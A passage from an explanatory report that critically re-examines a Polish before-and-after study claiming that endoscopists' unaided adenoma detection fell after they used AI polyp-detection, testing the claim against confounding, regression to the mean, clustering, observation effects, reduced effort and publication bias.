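The old ADR divided by the new one is 28.4 / 22.4, or 1.27, which gives an E-value of about 1.9. An unrecorded patient characteristic could account for the whole fall if it made doctors 1.9 times as likely to find an adenoma and was 1.9 times as common among patients in the first period as in the second. The weaker its link to adenomas, the more unevenly it would need to be spread between the periods. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.69 gives a slightly lower E-value, about 1.7.

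Among the characteristics the clinics recorded, being 60 or over made adenoma detection 2.4 times as likely. A hidden characteristic with an equally strong link could explain the entire fall only if it were about 1.6 times as common in the first period as in the second. The share of patients aged 60 or over was only about 1.1 times as high. Being a man made detection 1.3 times as likely, and a hidden characteristic with that weaker link would have to be about six times as common in the first period. One ordinary difference between the two groups of patients is therefore unlikely to explain the entire fall, although several smaller ones in the same direction could add up.

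A much smaller hidden difference between the patients would make the result inconclusive. The E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect is 1.3. A hidden characteristic about as strongly linked to adenomas as the patient's sex, and about 1.3 times as common in the first period, would make the fall statistically indistinguishable from none. The share of men changed by a factor of 1.2 between the periods, so an unrecorded change of roughly that size is quite possible.

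The figure of 1.9 is also too reassuring about the screening suspension. An E-value assumes that the hidden factor is present in both periods, but unevenly. The suspension was absent from the first period and present for most of the second, so its influence on the comparison depends almost entirely on how strongly it affects detection. It would need to reduce detection by about a fifth to explain the whole fall, but a reduction of about 6%, which is less than two points on an ADR of 28.4%, would be enough to make the fall statistically inconclusive.

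The suspension was national, so researchers could measure its effect at clinics that had not introduced AI. If the ADR among diagnostic patients at those clinics also fell that winter, they could subtract that fall from the six points. Budzyń and colleagues did not include such a comparison.

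## Checking for regression to the mean and for chance

After an unusually high or low measurement, the next one tends to be closer to average, even when the thing being measured hasn't changed. This is regression to the mean, and in a before-and-after study it can look just like the effect of a new tool.

In a hypothetical group of 100 clinics, half have a true ADR of 25% and half have a true ADR of 31%, and neither the doctors nor the kind of patients they see change. Each quarter, luck in which patients come in is equally likely to raise or lower a clinic's score by three points. In the first quarter, about 25 clinics will score 22%, 50 will score 28% and 25 will score 34%. The clinics at 34% are all 31% clinics that had a lucky quarter. Half of them will be lucky again next quarter, so their average will fall three points to 31%. The clinics at 22% will rise by three points for the same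 reason, and the average of all 100 will stay at 28%.

A researcher who studied only the clinics at 34% would see a fall, while one who studied all 100 would see no change. The illusion arises only when clinics are selected for an extreme first measurement, as *Regression toward the mean* also states. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* notes that groups can regress as well as individuals, and that without a comparison group, people can easily mistake this movement for the effect of a programme.

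Still, attributing a drop in scores to regression to the mean explains little on its own. *Scientific Misunderstanding* quotes an older remark that to say scores changed "because of regression" is to say only that "they have changed because they have changed". Anyone who raises the objection has to name what temporarily raised the first scores and estimate how much it raised them.

### The four clinics

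Budzyń and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and readers can check it against the counts for each clinic. The paper gives these counts for the first period and for both periods together, so subtraction gives the counts for the second. Apart from the starting rates, the figures in this table are calculated from those published counts.

| Clinic | ADR before | ADR after | Change | Expected from regression alone | Expected if every clinic lost 21% of its ADR |
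|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 | −0.1 | −6.3 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 | +1.0 | −4.6 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 | −1.7 | −8.5 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 | +0.8 | −4.9 |

The expected regression depends on how much of the difference between the clinics was luck to begin with:

expected second score = average + *r* × (first score − average)

Here *r* is the share of the variation between clinics that is real. The four starting rates have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, or a variance of about 68. Chance differences in which patients arrive account for about 10 of that, because an ADR near 28% in 200 patients has a standard error of about 3.2 points. So *r* is about 0.85, and each clinic should drift about 15% of the way back towards the average. MacKenzie and colleagues used the same idea, called shrinkage, to correct the scores of doctors with few examinations.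 In a simulated year of data, adding shrinkage to the adjustment for patient differences raised the correlation between ADR and true ability from 0.77 to 0.88.

Regression to the mean would be expected to account for less than two points of Clinic 3's twelve-point fall. It should have raised Clinics 2 and 4 by about a point each, but both fell. Each of those two falls is small enough to be chance, so neither is strong evidence on its own. More fundamentally, regression among the four clinics cannot lower their average. It can help explain why Clinic 3 fell further than Clinic 2, but not why the four together fell by six points.

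The value of *r* is rough because four clinics are too few to measure a spread well. It would also be too high if the clinics' rates swing from quarter to quarter for reasons other than sampling luck, such as an unusual number of surveillance patients at Clinic 3 that autumn. If these temporary swings had a standard deviation of five points, *r* would drop to about 0.5 and regression would account for nearly six points of Clinic 3's fall. But Clinics 2 and 4 should then have risen by about three points each, and the average would still not have moved.

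Regression to the mean could explain the overall result only if the four clinics were picked because their average was high in the autumn of 2021. ACCEPT might have preferred clinics with high detection rates, or someone might have noticed the fall first and then decided to study it. The paper's account of the study mentions neither, and two of the four clinics started at 22% or 23%, which is hard to reconcile with selection for high rates. Even if the trial had picked its clinics from the top fifth of a population with the same spread, based on that autumn's rates, their average would have fallen by less than two percentage points, assuming the only regression came from chance differences in which patients each clinic saw.

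Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern: a clinic with a low ADR has less room to get worse. The last column of the table shows a simple version of this idea, in which every clinic loses the same fraction of its detections, so those with a high ADR lose more percentage points. Given the noise, the actual falls fit this reasonably well. There may be no pattern to explain, though, because chance differences among patients could easily make the falls this unequal. A standard test for differences between the four changes gives a p-value of about 0.34.

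### How much detection rates move without AI

A Polish trial from a decade earlier gives an example of regression to the mean. Kaminski, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Leadership training to improve adenoma detection rate in screening colonoscopy*, selected the heads of 40 screening centres because their ADRs in 2011 were below 25%. They randomised half to a training course and sent the other half only feedback on their own figures. Because the heads were selected for a low first measurement, their ADRs should rise afterwards even if the feedback does nothing.

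The feedback group's average rose by 1.1 points, from 18.5% to 19.6%, in the second half of 2012, and in 2013 it was 2.3 points above its starting level. Those gains include any effect of the feedback and any national trend, as well as regression. The leaders had each done about 290 examinations in the first year, so chance affected their scores a little less than those of the Polish clinics in the AI study. Even so, if a group chosen for its extreme scores gained only one or two points, it is difficult to attribute six points to regression in a group with no known selection.

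Evidence on how clinics' ADRs change over time is also reassuring, but not conclusive. *Longitudinal Assessment of Colonoscopy Quality Indicators* (Hernandez, 2014) followed 370 gastroenterologists in 11 American practices over six years and 368,157 colonoscopies. The average ADR was stable at nine practices and rose by about half a point per quarter at the other two. The gaps between practices also persisted, which supports treating most of the difference between the Polish clinics as real. A six-point drop from one quarter to the next would be far larger than that drift.

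However, those practices averaged about 1,400 examinations per quarter, seven times as many as each Polish clinic in the first period, so chance affected their scores much less. A six-year trend can also look stable despite a single bad quarter, and those years may not have included any disruption like the suspension of a national screening programme.

### Five of the 19 doctors

The result also depends heavily on a few people. Among the 14 male endoscopists, the ADR fell from 25.2% to 22.4% (a change of −2.9 points, confidence interval −8.0 to 2.3). Among the five women, it fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. If everyone had kept their earlier rates, the women would have found an adenoma in about 26 more patients in the second period, and the men in about 14 more. By this calculation from the published counts, the five women account for about two-thirds of the fall, though they did only roughly a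 quarter of the examinations.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the harm might be more pronounced among female endoscopists. The difference between the change in women's ADR and the change in men's is larger than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.02 by a simple calculation). But the paper reports the change in ADR for 17 subgroups, defined by clinic, specialty, the doctor's sex, the patient's age and sex, and the reason for referral. With that many subgroups, it is not surprising to find a difference this large among them. Picking the most striking subgroup after seeing the results also selects an extreme value, so a repeat of the study would probably find a smaller gap. The women's starting rate is close to Clinic 3's 39.7%, so several of them may work there. If they do, the large fall at that clinic and the large fall among women partly reflect the same patients.

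The figures for individual doctors are even less informative. On average, each doctor did 42 examinations without AI before and 34 after. With so few examinations, a doctor's ADR would rise or fall by ten points or more about a third of the time even if their skill had not changed. MacKenzie and colleagues calculated that with 50 examinations in each period, a comparison has only a 20% chance of detecting a real change between an ADR of 26% and one of 36%.

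The direction of the changes is somewhat more informative than their size. Budzyń and colleagues report that only four doctors had a higher ADR after AI arrived. Their chart leaves out four doctors who did fewer than ten examinations in one of the periods. If the count covers only the 15 doctors in the chart, and the other 11 all fell, a fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided about 12% of the time. If it covers all 19, and the other 15 all fell, the chance is about 2%.

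The Norwegian trial shows how misleading individual changes can be. Pedersen and colleagues list the detection rates of their 13 endoscopists before they used CADe and after it was removed. The changes ranged from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 13, while the overall rate hardly changed (29.7% and 30.0%). They call six of the doctors "deskilled" and five "upskilled". Yet two of the six had done only 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and one of those two fell from 22% to 12%, a figure based on just three patients with a polyp. Calculated from the published counts, the 13 changes have a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Chance differences in which patients each doctor saw would produce about 7.3, so the trial gives no evidence that some doctors truly got worse and others improved.

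### Why the number of patients overstates the evidence

The main p-value of 0.0089 means that if the true detection rate had been the same in both periods, a difference of at least six points would occur about nine times in 1,000. That is fairly strong but not overwhelming evidence against chance. If endoscopists had found adenomas in ten more patients in the second period (155 instead of 145), the p-value would have been above 0.05.

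The calculation treats the 1,443 examinations as independent, but 19 doctors did all of them. If one doctor had a bad winter because of illness or trouble at home, all of that doctor's patients would be affected, and counting each of them as independent evidence of a general decline would exaggerate how much we know. Statisticians call this clustering. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7* explains that the confidence interval is too narrow when an analysis ignores differences between centres.

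Budzyń and colleagues allowed for some clustering in their regression model by giving each doctor a random intercept, which lets some doctors have a higher detection rate than others throughout. But the model assumes that every doctor's odds of detection changed by the same ratio after AI was introduced. If doctors differ in how much they change, the uncertainty about the average change depends on the number of doctors as well as the number of patients, and a model with only random intercepts omits the uncertainty that comes from those differences.

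In the leadership trial, by contrast, Michał Kamiński and colleagues allowed for each doctor's detection rate to shift by a different amount in each phase. Kamiński, who led the trial, also co-authored the Polish AI study.

How much the omission matters depends on how much the doctors' true changes vary. Thompson, Fielding and colleagues, in the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design* (2016), described a simulation of trials in which groups receive an intervention at different times. They analysed the simulated data with the usual model, which has one random effect per group and assumes that the effects of time and of the intervention do not vary between groups. *Bias and inference from misspecified mixed‐effect models in stepped wedge trial analysis* reports that this model performed well when that assumption held. When the effects varied, its standard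 errors averaged less than a third of those from models that allowed for the variation.

An error that large is unlikely in the Polish study. Its published standard error is about 2.3 points. If the doctors' true changes varied with a standard deviation of eight points, they would typically range from a fall of 14 points to a rise of two. With 19 doctors doing similar numbers of examinations, the standard error would then increase to about 2.9 points, and the confidence interval would just about reach zero. The difference between the male and female doctors hints at this kind of variation, but the Norwegian figures and the similar changes at the four Polish clinics are evidence against it. Budzyń and colleagues could use their data to check, by refitting their model with a separate change for each doctor.

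### Treating the four clinics as the units

The most cautious approach is to treat each clinic as one observation, weighted equally. Doctors at the same clinic share equipment, schedules and a source of patients, so anything that changed at a clinic that winter could have affected all of them. The evidence then consists of the four changes in the table: −8.4, −0.8, −12.1 and −3.8 points.

Their average, calculated from the published counts, is −6.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −14 to +2 and a p-value of about 0.09. The estimated fall is as large as before but no longer statistically significant.

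Even if the ADR had truly fallen by six points at every clinic, this test would give a significant result less than half the time with samples of this size. Its 95% interval is wider than the published one almost entirely because there are only four numbers from which to estimate the spread, so it has to extend 3.18 standard errors on either side of the average instead of the usual 1.96. The standard error itself is 2.5 points, hardly more than the 2.3 in the published analysis, so the clinics do not disagree much more than we would expect from chance differences between patients. Counting the clinics where the ADR fell has the same problem. It fell at all four, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight.

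When there are few clusters, standard methods err in the opposite direction and tend to produce too many false positives, according to the literature that *Tuberculosis in Prisons* reviews. The Polish result also depends on one clinic. Only Clinic 3 had a significant fall in ADR by itself, with an interval from −21.4 to −2.8 (the paper omits the last minus sign). At the other three clinics together, the ADR fell by about 4.5 points, with an interval from −9.5 to 0.6.

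The true uncertainty is probably between what the published analysis and the four-clinic test suggest. A standard error of 2.5 to 3 points would allow for some real variation between doctors and clinics without discarding most of the data. The p-value would then be between 0.01 and 0.05, and the confidence interval would run from a fall of about 12 points to a fall close to zero. Chance differences between patients are therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop.

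None of these calculations can account for an event that affected all four Polish clinics at once. *The use of disaggregate data in evaluations of public health interventions* gives an example in which 3,000 shops provide hardly more information than 100, because the same events affect sales in all of them. If the winter or the screening suspension lowered detection at all four clinics, the fall would look consistent and statistically convincing, and adding more patients or doctors from the same months would only make it look more convincing.

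## Checking for observation effects and for reduced effort

The start of a research trial is one event that happens at every participating clinic at about the same time, and it may change how carefully doctors work. People often behave differently when they know they are being observed. This is called the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where researchers studied workers in the 1920s and 1930s. *Measuring the observer (Hawthorne) effect on adenoma detection rates* (Taghiakbari, Coman and colleagues, 2023) cites a Canadian study in which hand-hygiene dispenser use roughly tripled when an observer was present.

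### How much observation changes detection

The largest estimate for colonoscopy comes from a hospital in Basel. In *Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate* (Vavricka, Sulz and colleagues, 2016), nurses discreetly timed how long seven experienced gastroenterologists spent drawing the camera back out and inspecting the lining. After four and a half months, the researchers told the doctors about the timing and continued it for another four and a half. Once the doctors knew, their median withdrawal time rose from 4.5 to 7.3 minutes in examinations where they removed nothing. Their ADR rose from 21.4% to 36.0%.

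Like the Polish study, this one was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so the same objections apply. In the second phase, the doctors also had to estimate their withdrawal time after each examination, which would have reminded them of the recommended six-minute minimum. The 15-point rise may therefore be due as much to this prompt to slow down as to the feeling of being watched.

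In Montreal, Taghiakbari and colleagues compared 327 colonoscopies that a research assistant observed and filmed in 2021 with 360 that the same four doctors had done unobserved in 2020. The ADR was 39.4% with the observer and 28.3% without. After adjusting for the patients' age, sex and reason for examination, among other things, they report a "relative risk" of 1.51. This looks like an odds ratio, because their unadjusted figure of 1.65 matches the ratio of the odds, while the ratio of the two rates is 1.39. If so, the adjusted result implies an ADR of about 37% under observation, a gain of nine points. Only one of the four doctors improved significantly, and that doctor did about half of the observed examinations.

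Other studies found smaller effects. *The impact of video recording colonoscopy on adenoma detection rates* reported a rise in the ADR with filming that was not statistically significant, and again only one doctor clearly improved. *The Impact of Colonoscopy Quality Control Table on Adenoma Detection Rates* (Deng, Zhi and colleagues, 2016) studied a Chinese hospital that began recording and regularly reviewing its doctors' results. The share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp rose from 27.6% to 32.6%.

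Randomised evidence also suggests a modest effect. Taghiakbari and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of five randomised trials in which the ADR was 33.9% with a second observer in the room and 29.5% without. Some of that gain presumably came from polyps the second observer spotted. Another pooled analysis, of 14 studies, found no difference when a trainee attended. Observation might produce a change of six points, but the largest estimates of its effect come from the weakest designs.

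### Which way observation would bias the Polish result

Observation could have created a false fall in detection rates only if the Polish doctors were watched more closely before they had AI than after. The timing of the ACCEPT trial suggests they were watched more closely after. The trial began at these clinics when the AI arrived in December 2021, and according to the University of Oslo, its main short-term outcomes are the detection rates of adenomas and advanced adenomas.

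If being in a trial made the endoscopists more careful, it would have hidden part of any deskilling. Suppose it raised detection by a tenth. Without any effect of AI, the unaided ADR would then have risen from 28.4% to about 31%, so the fall to 22.4% would mean a loss of almost nine points.

But the extra observation may have been slight. ACCEPT enrols only screening patients, so the clinics probably had few people to enrol while Poland's screening programme was suspended. The researchers also began collecting data for the deskilling study only after the second period had ended, so the doctors may not have known that anyone would compare their days without AI with the previous autumn.

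Monitoring in the baseline months is the bigger unknown. Budzyń and colleagues do not report whether the clinics audited detection or gave doctors feedback in either period. Preparations for the trial could have drawn attention to the ADR that autumn, before the AI was switched on. Doctors' ADRs in the screening programme were also being tracked a decade earlier, when the Polish leadership trial used them to select doctors. If they were still being tracked in 2021, the doctors lost a reason to be careful when screening stopped. Either possibility would have made the starting rate unusually high and so exaggerated the fall. There is no evidence that either happened, and the start of the trial would have had the opposite effect. Observation is therefore a weaker objection to the Polish finding than the possible changes in the patients.

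### Knowing that the AI is off

A related problem is that doctors always know whether CADe is on. A doctor who trusts the tool may expect to find less without it and give up on a difficult stretch of bowel sooner. Another may hurry through the days without AI. Doctors may also feel less secure without the AI and search harder, so the direction of this bias is uncertain.

Two randomised trials show that the way doctors search can change the ADR immediately, without changing their underlying skill. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* reports a trial of 400 patients at four institutions. Doctors who had eye-tracking and feedback on where they were looking had an ADR of 53.3%, against 39.2% in ordinary examinations. *Automatic Quality Control System and Adenoma Detection Rates During Routine Colonoscopy* reports a trial of 1,254 adults whose doctors started with low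 or moderate detection rates. The ADR was 32.7% with an automatic quality control system and 22.6% without it. Both trials tested ways of improving the search, but if better searching can raise the ADR by ten points or more, a modest decline in care could plausibly lower it by six.

Less careful searching only on days without AI would not explain all of the Polish figures, though, because detection was also below its earlier level on days with AI. Unless chance or a difference in patients caused that gap, the doctors were also searching less carefully with the AI on.

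### Lost effort or lost ability

The speed of the fall, which Venet Osmani questioned, is the best reason to think that the Polish doctors' behaviour changed rather than their ability. If the patients in the two periods were alike, the simple formula linking the ADR to the chance of finding each adenoma implies that this chance fell by about 24%. If skill is lost at a steady rate, the meta-analysis of skill decay implies that three months after people stop using a skill, they have lost a little over a quarter of the accuracy they gained in training.

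By that estimate, the Polish doctors would have lost their skill almost as fast as people who had stopped practising. Yet they were still doing colonoscopies in those months, nearly half of them without AI. Their long experience should also have protected them, and in the interview carried by The Hospitalist, the researchers said they had assumed that experienced clinicians would be less affected. Experience protects skill better than it protects motivation, so the result is less surprising if the doctors were trying less hard. Randomised experiments on other tasks have also found that people persist less once AI help ends.

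The kinds of adenoma the doctors missed do not help to distinguish reduced effort from lost skill. In Montreal, observation raised the overall ADR but hardly changed the detection of advanced adenomas (5.8% against 5.0%). This resembles the Polish pattern and would fit a change in effort, but a loss of skill would also affect mostly small growths.

Some changes are hard to class as either effort or ability. Experienced endoscopists have learned where to look. *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which doctors who found more polyps kept their gaze on a U-shaped area at the bottom of the screen. If months of waiting for the AI's marks disrupt that pattern, a doctor might search badly without the AI while trying as hard as ever. Such a habit could form faster than a skill decays, but a reminder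 to concentrate might not undo it. *Computer-Aided Detection in Colonoscopy* (2026), an article for practising gastroenterologists, shows little concern about such changes, much as the letter that proposed skill reallocation does.

A lapse in effort may be no milder a problem for patients than a loss of skill. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) argues that a high ADR predicts fewer later cancers probably because it reflects how meticulously a doctor inspects the bowel. If so, a fall in the ADR caused by careless inspection should worry patients.

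Experts who have begun to put less effort into their own decisions would also be less reliable supervisors of AI. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence at Brunel University of London, notes in the Science Media Centre's collection of comments that people often expect a human to oversee every decision an AI makes. Tucker also reads the Polish paper as showing that AI still finds more cancers overall. The study cannot support this, because it compared adenoma detection, not cancer detection, on days with and without AI.

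### Eye-tracking experiments

Two laboratory experiments are the main evidence for how AI might make people search less. In one, which Levartovsky and Kopylov cited in their letter, Troya and colleagues showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 21 people, 11 experienced and ten novices. Seventeen of the videos contained one polyp each. The other 12 contained none, but the CADe system had wrongly marked something in each of them. Everyone watched all the videos twice, once with the system's marks and once without, at least three weeks apart. They wore eye-tracking glasses and pressed a button when they saw a polyp.

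The median distance their eyes travelled fell from 249 cm without CADe to 233 cm with it, or about 6%. In the videos without polyps, where they should have kept searching, it fell from 369 to 330 cm, or about 11%. They also mistook normal lining for a polyp more often with CADe, in a median of six videos instead of four. But they were hardly any faster with CADe (2.90 seconds, against 2.97 without it), even though the software usually marked a polyp after 1.16 seconds.

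Less eye movement did not lead to more missed polyps. The participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps, and CADe did not change the number. Because they found so many in both conditions, the test left little room for a difference. The participants also knew beforehand whether CADe would be on, and they were watching someone else's recording, so they could not steer the camera to look behind a fold. A study listed by Syfrah, a directory of clinical trials, was designed to track doctors' gaze with and without CADe during live colonoscopies, where the doctors would control the camera.

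The other experiment tested what happens when people expect help that has not yet arrived. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues presented it at a conference as *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (2019), and a journal version followed in 2020. Fifty-two non-experts searched artificial images, made to resemble mammograms, for clusters of tiny calcium specks, which can be a sign of breast cancer. Each person searched 100 images with computer help and 100 without. In the condition with help, they searched alone first and then saw the computer's marks, as some radiologists do in practice.

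Eye-tracking of 48 participants showed that they looked at less of the image in that first search than they did when no help was coming (p < 0.0001). They detected more of the targets that the computer marked than they did without its help. Detection of the targets it failed to mark did not differ significantly (p = 0.59), although a less thorough search should have made them miss more of these.

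Budzyń and colleagues support their explanation by citing the journal version, which they misdescribe. They write that physicians' ability to detect cancer "decreased significantly when AI support was expected". The participants were not physicians, and the decrease was in how much of the image they looked at.

Radiologists can even perform better while looking at less of an image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas of a mammogram and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. According to the Radiological Society of North America, 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. A narrower search may work well as long as the AI is there to point out what the radiologist has skipped.

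Neither Troya and colleagues nor Du-Crow and colleagues tested people after the help was withdrawn. Troya's participants searched less while the marks were displayed, and Du-Crow's searched less when they expected marks within moments. The Polish doctors expected no marks on days without AI. A narrower search could explain the fall in their unaided detection only if it persisted as a habit on days when they knew the AI would not catch what they missed. Such a habit is plausible after months of use, but these experiments were too short to show whether it forms.

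### How to tell effort from skill

Effort can return faster than skill, so a return to the old detection rate within days of permanently losing the AI would suggest that reduced effort had caused the drop. It would also fit the Norwegian suggestion that the effect fades after withdrawal. But such a quick recovery would be hard to observe in live colonoscopies. By a standard power calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a change between 22.4% and 28.4% requires roughly 800 examinations in each period. At their pace that winter, the four Polish clinics would have needed about seven weeks to do 800.

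Researchers could also give doctors a reason to try harder, such as a reward or open timing like that in Basel. A rise in detection alone would not show that AI had reduced effort, because the Basel doctors improved without ever having used it. Researchers would also need a comparison group with no exposure to AI. Suppose open timing raises detection from 28% to 34% among the unexposed doctors. If detection rises from 22% to 34% among doctors who have used AI, they had been holding back. If it rises only to 28%, the six-point gap remains even when everyone is trying, and lost skill or an ingrained habit becomes the better explanation.

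Withdrawal time can reveal hurrying if someone measures it with a clock. In Montreal, the observed doctors appeared faster than the unobserved ones (6.9 minutes against 8.0), but the unobserved doctors had reported their own times and may have rounded them up. Even if inspections turned out no shorter on AI-off days, effort could still have dropped, because a doctor can look for eight minutes without paying much attention. In the gaze-guidance trial, researchers tracked eye movements because doctors' detection varies considerably even when they take enough time.

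The most direct test of ability is to have doctors watch a fixed set of recorded examinations with known polyps, without AI, before they start using it and again some months later. Doctors who know they are being tested will probably concentrate. If their scores stay the same while their detection in the clinic falls, they can still recognise polyps, and the problem lies in how they search or which patients they see. If their scores also fall, they have probably lost some skill. The videos would have to be harder than those used by Troya and colleagues, in which nearly all participants found nearly all the polyps. Even a difficult set would test only recognition, because a doctor watching a recording does not have to expose the lining behind each fold.

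## Checking how publication and retelling shape the evidence

Any hospital that uses CADe and records its ADR could repeat the Polish comparison with its own data. A fall in its doctors' unaided detection would be newsworthy, so researchers would have more reason to write it up, and journals more reason to accept it, than if nothing had changed. Publication bias, the distortion that results when striking findings are published more often than dull ones, can mislead readers even if every published study is honest and careful.

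### The significance filter

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The Polish study's standard error is about 2.3 points, so a difference has to reach about 4.5 points (1.96 × 2.3) to qualify.

Suppose the true fall is three points and many teams run a study of this size. Because of chance, their estimates will scatter around three. Only about one team in four will find a fall of 4.5 points or more, and those teams will report an average fall of 5.9 points, almost twice the true one. If the other teams never publish, every published estimate will be too high, although nobody has done anything wrong. This is the significance filter. The same calculation for other true falls gives these results:

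| True fall | Studies that find a significant fall | Average fall those studies report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 5.4 points |
| 3 points | 26% | 5.9 points |
| 6 points | 74% | 7.0 points |
| 9 points | 97% | 9.1 points |

If only statistically significant results are published, a published fall of six points is hard to interpret. If the true fall were three points, the average fall among significant results would be about six points, and it would not be much lower if there were no true fall at all. The true fall that best fits a published six would be about 3.5 points.

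But publication filters the results this strongly only if studies that don't find a significant fall go unpublished, and nobody knows how many hospitals have looked for one. If the true fall is three points, there should be about three unpublished studies for every published one. If there is no true fall, it would take about 40 studies to produce one significant fall.

Some null results are published. The Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), appeared 19 days before the Polish paper, and the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues followed in June 2026. Neither found a decline in unaided detection. The correction for selective publication should therefore be smaller than the drop from 6 to 3.5 points, though we can't calculate it exactly.

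Selective publication probably affects studies like the Polish one more than trials like the Norwegian one. A team that compares existing records can drop a dull result without anyone knowing. Pedersen and colleagues collected data for the Norwegian trial from November 2021 to June 2025, and a project that long is much harder to abandon quietly.

Budzyń and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found no earlier original research on the deskilling risk of AI in colonoscopy. But their search required the word "deskilling", so it would have missed a study that found detection without AI remained stable and didn't use that word.

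When many studies exist, statisticians can look for signs that others are missing. One method is a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, so a gap on one side suggests that some went unpublished. No one appears to have run such a test on studies of deskilling by AI, or pooled their results in a meta-analysis. Either would be premature, because these tests usually need at least ten studies and Sánchez found direct evidence of skill loss in only one.

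### What the researchers fixed in advance

Preregistration means publicly recording a planned comparison before seeing the data. Without it, researchers can try several comparisons and report the most striking, sometimes without noticing.

The registration number in the Polish paper belongs to the ACCEPT trial, whose entry on ganjoho.jp doesn't cover the diagnostic patients or the question of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues mention "prespecified exclusion criteria" but don't name a public document that specifies them.

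They therefore had some freedom in how to make the comparison. They could have used a window other than three months, kept the first 100 examinations at each clinic, counted serrated lesions or chosen a different measure of detection. Four decisions with two options each allow 16 versions of the analysis. Some would probably show a larger fall than others, though they would not give 16 separate chances of a significant result because they would mostly use the same patients. The researchers' choices are conventional, and the ADR is the obvious main outcome. They offer to share their data and code under certain conditions, so someone else could run the other versions and see how much the result changes.

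The Polish result changed slightly before publication. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, a review that appeared months before the Polish paper, gave the second-period ADR as 22.1%, with a p-value of 0.006, instead of the published 22.4%. The review's confidence intervals match 226 patients with an adenoma out of 795 in the first period and 147 out of 665 in the second. The published count is the same for the first period but 145 out of 648 for the second. The researchers seem to have removed 17 second-period examinations before publication, two of them with adenomas. The Polish paper does not mention this change, but the change made the fall in ADR slightly smaller, so it gives no reason to suspect that the researchers were looking for a more impressive number.

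The Polish researchers made no sample-size calculation. Pedersen and colleagues did, and reported an 87% chance (the study's power) of detecting a five-point rise in PDR-5. A standard calculation confirms that figure for all their doctors together, but gives a little under 60% for the experienced or inexperienced doctors alone. They planned to analyse the two groups separately, so a null result from either is less reassuring than the reported power suggests.

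### Interests on both sides

Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as the first in any field of medicine to suggest that exposure to AI might harm outcomes that matter to patients. A first finding of harm attracts citations and reporters, so researchers and journals have a reason to prefer it to a finding of no change. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the study's leaders, told Fortune (2025) that the results were a surprise, which suggests the team did not set out to find harm. But surprising results are also easier to publish, so publication bias remains a concern.

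Four of the paper's 21 authors declare fees or equipment loans from Olympus, which makes the AI tool used in the study. Those ties would give them a reason not to report that the product makes doctors worse. The European Commission and a Japanese public research agency funded the work but, according to the paper, had no role in the design or analysis.

Some of the authors also had views to defend. The paper cites a 2021 article by Yuichi Mori, Michael Bretthauer and Mette Kalager, *Hopes and hypes for artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening*. Mori later co-authored a pooled analysis of non-randomised studies that found CADe ineffective. The Polish result supports their suspicion that randomised trials exaggerate its benefits. Yet Mori and another author, Cesare Hassan, had also worked on a pooled analysis of randomised trials that found CADe raised the ADR, so their earlier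 publications reached different conclusions.

There are conflicts of interest behind the reassuring evidence too. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the team behind the Japanese study included developers of CADe systems, who would benefit from a finding that such products do no lasting harm. The editorial still judges the result credible because the researchers matched similar patients and measured performance objectively.

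Mori is an author of both the Polish study and the Norwegian trial. A researcher determined to show that AI harms doctors would have had little reason to help publish the Norwegian null result, and little reason to sign the Polish paper if the aim was to protect the makers of CADe. The Norwegian team also reported a result that contradicted their own hypothesis, which was that the benefits of CADe would persist after its removal. This makes simple bias a less believable explanation. But it is only one person's record, and we can't learn from it about results that other teams may not have published.

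### How the claim changed in retelling

Budzyń and colleagues wrote in their summary that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection. Later writers often turned this into a stronger or different claim.

A common error is to call the study a randomised trial. In the paper's abstract, "randomly assigned" refers to the schedule of days with and without AI, not to the before-and-after comparison. Heudel, Crochet and Filori call the study "a multicenter randomized trial" in a 2026 review in *ESMO Real World Data and Digital Oncology*. The blog post *AI in medicine* (2026) then reproduced their abstract, including the error.

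Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, make a subtler version of the same mistake. They write that the clinics randomly assigned colonoscopies to AI or no AI in order to evaluate quality before and after exposure, which makes the before-and-after comparison sound randomised. They then state as fact that AI exposure substantially reduced the doctors' ability. Their paper argues that AI safety researchers have overlooked deskilling, and a randomised demonstration of harm would greatly strengthen that argument.

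The error matters because readers who believe the researchers randomised the doctors' exposure to AI have little reason to ask whether the patients changed or what effect suspending the screening programme had. Heudel and colleagues also write that detection "remained stable" with AI, at 25.3%, but the clinics had no earlier AI-assisted rate to compare this with.

Retellings have also misreported who was affected. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* says the fall was greatest "among less experienced endoscopists", but every doctor in the Polish study had at least eight years of experience. The error makes the Polish result seem less worrying, because it suggests that expertise protects doctors from deskilling. It also makes the result easier to reconcile with the Japanese study that the editorial was written to discuss, which excluded examinations by novices.

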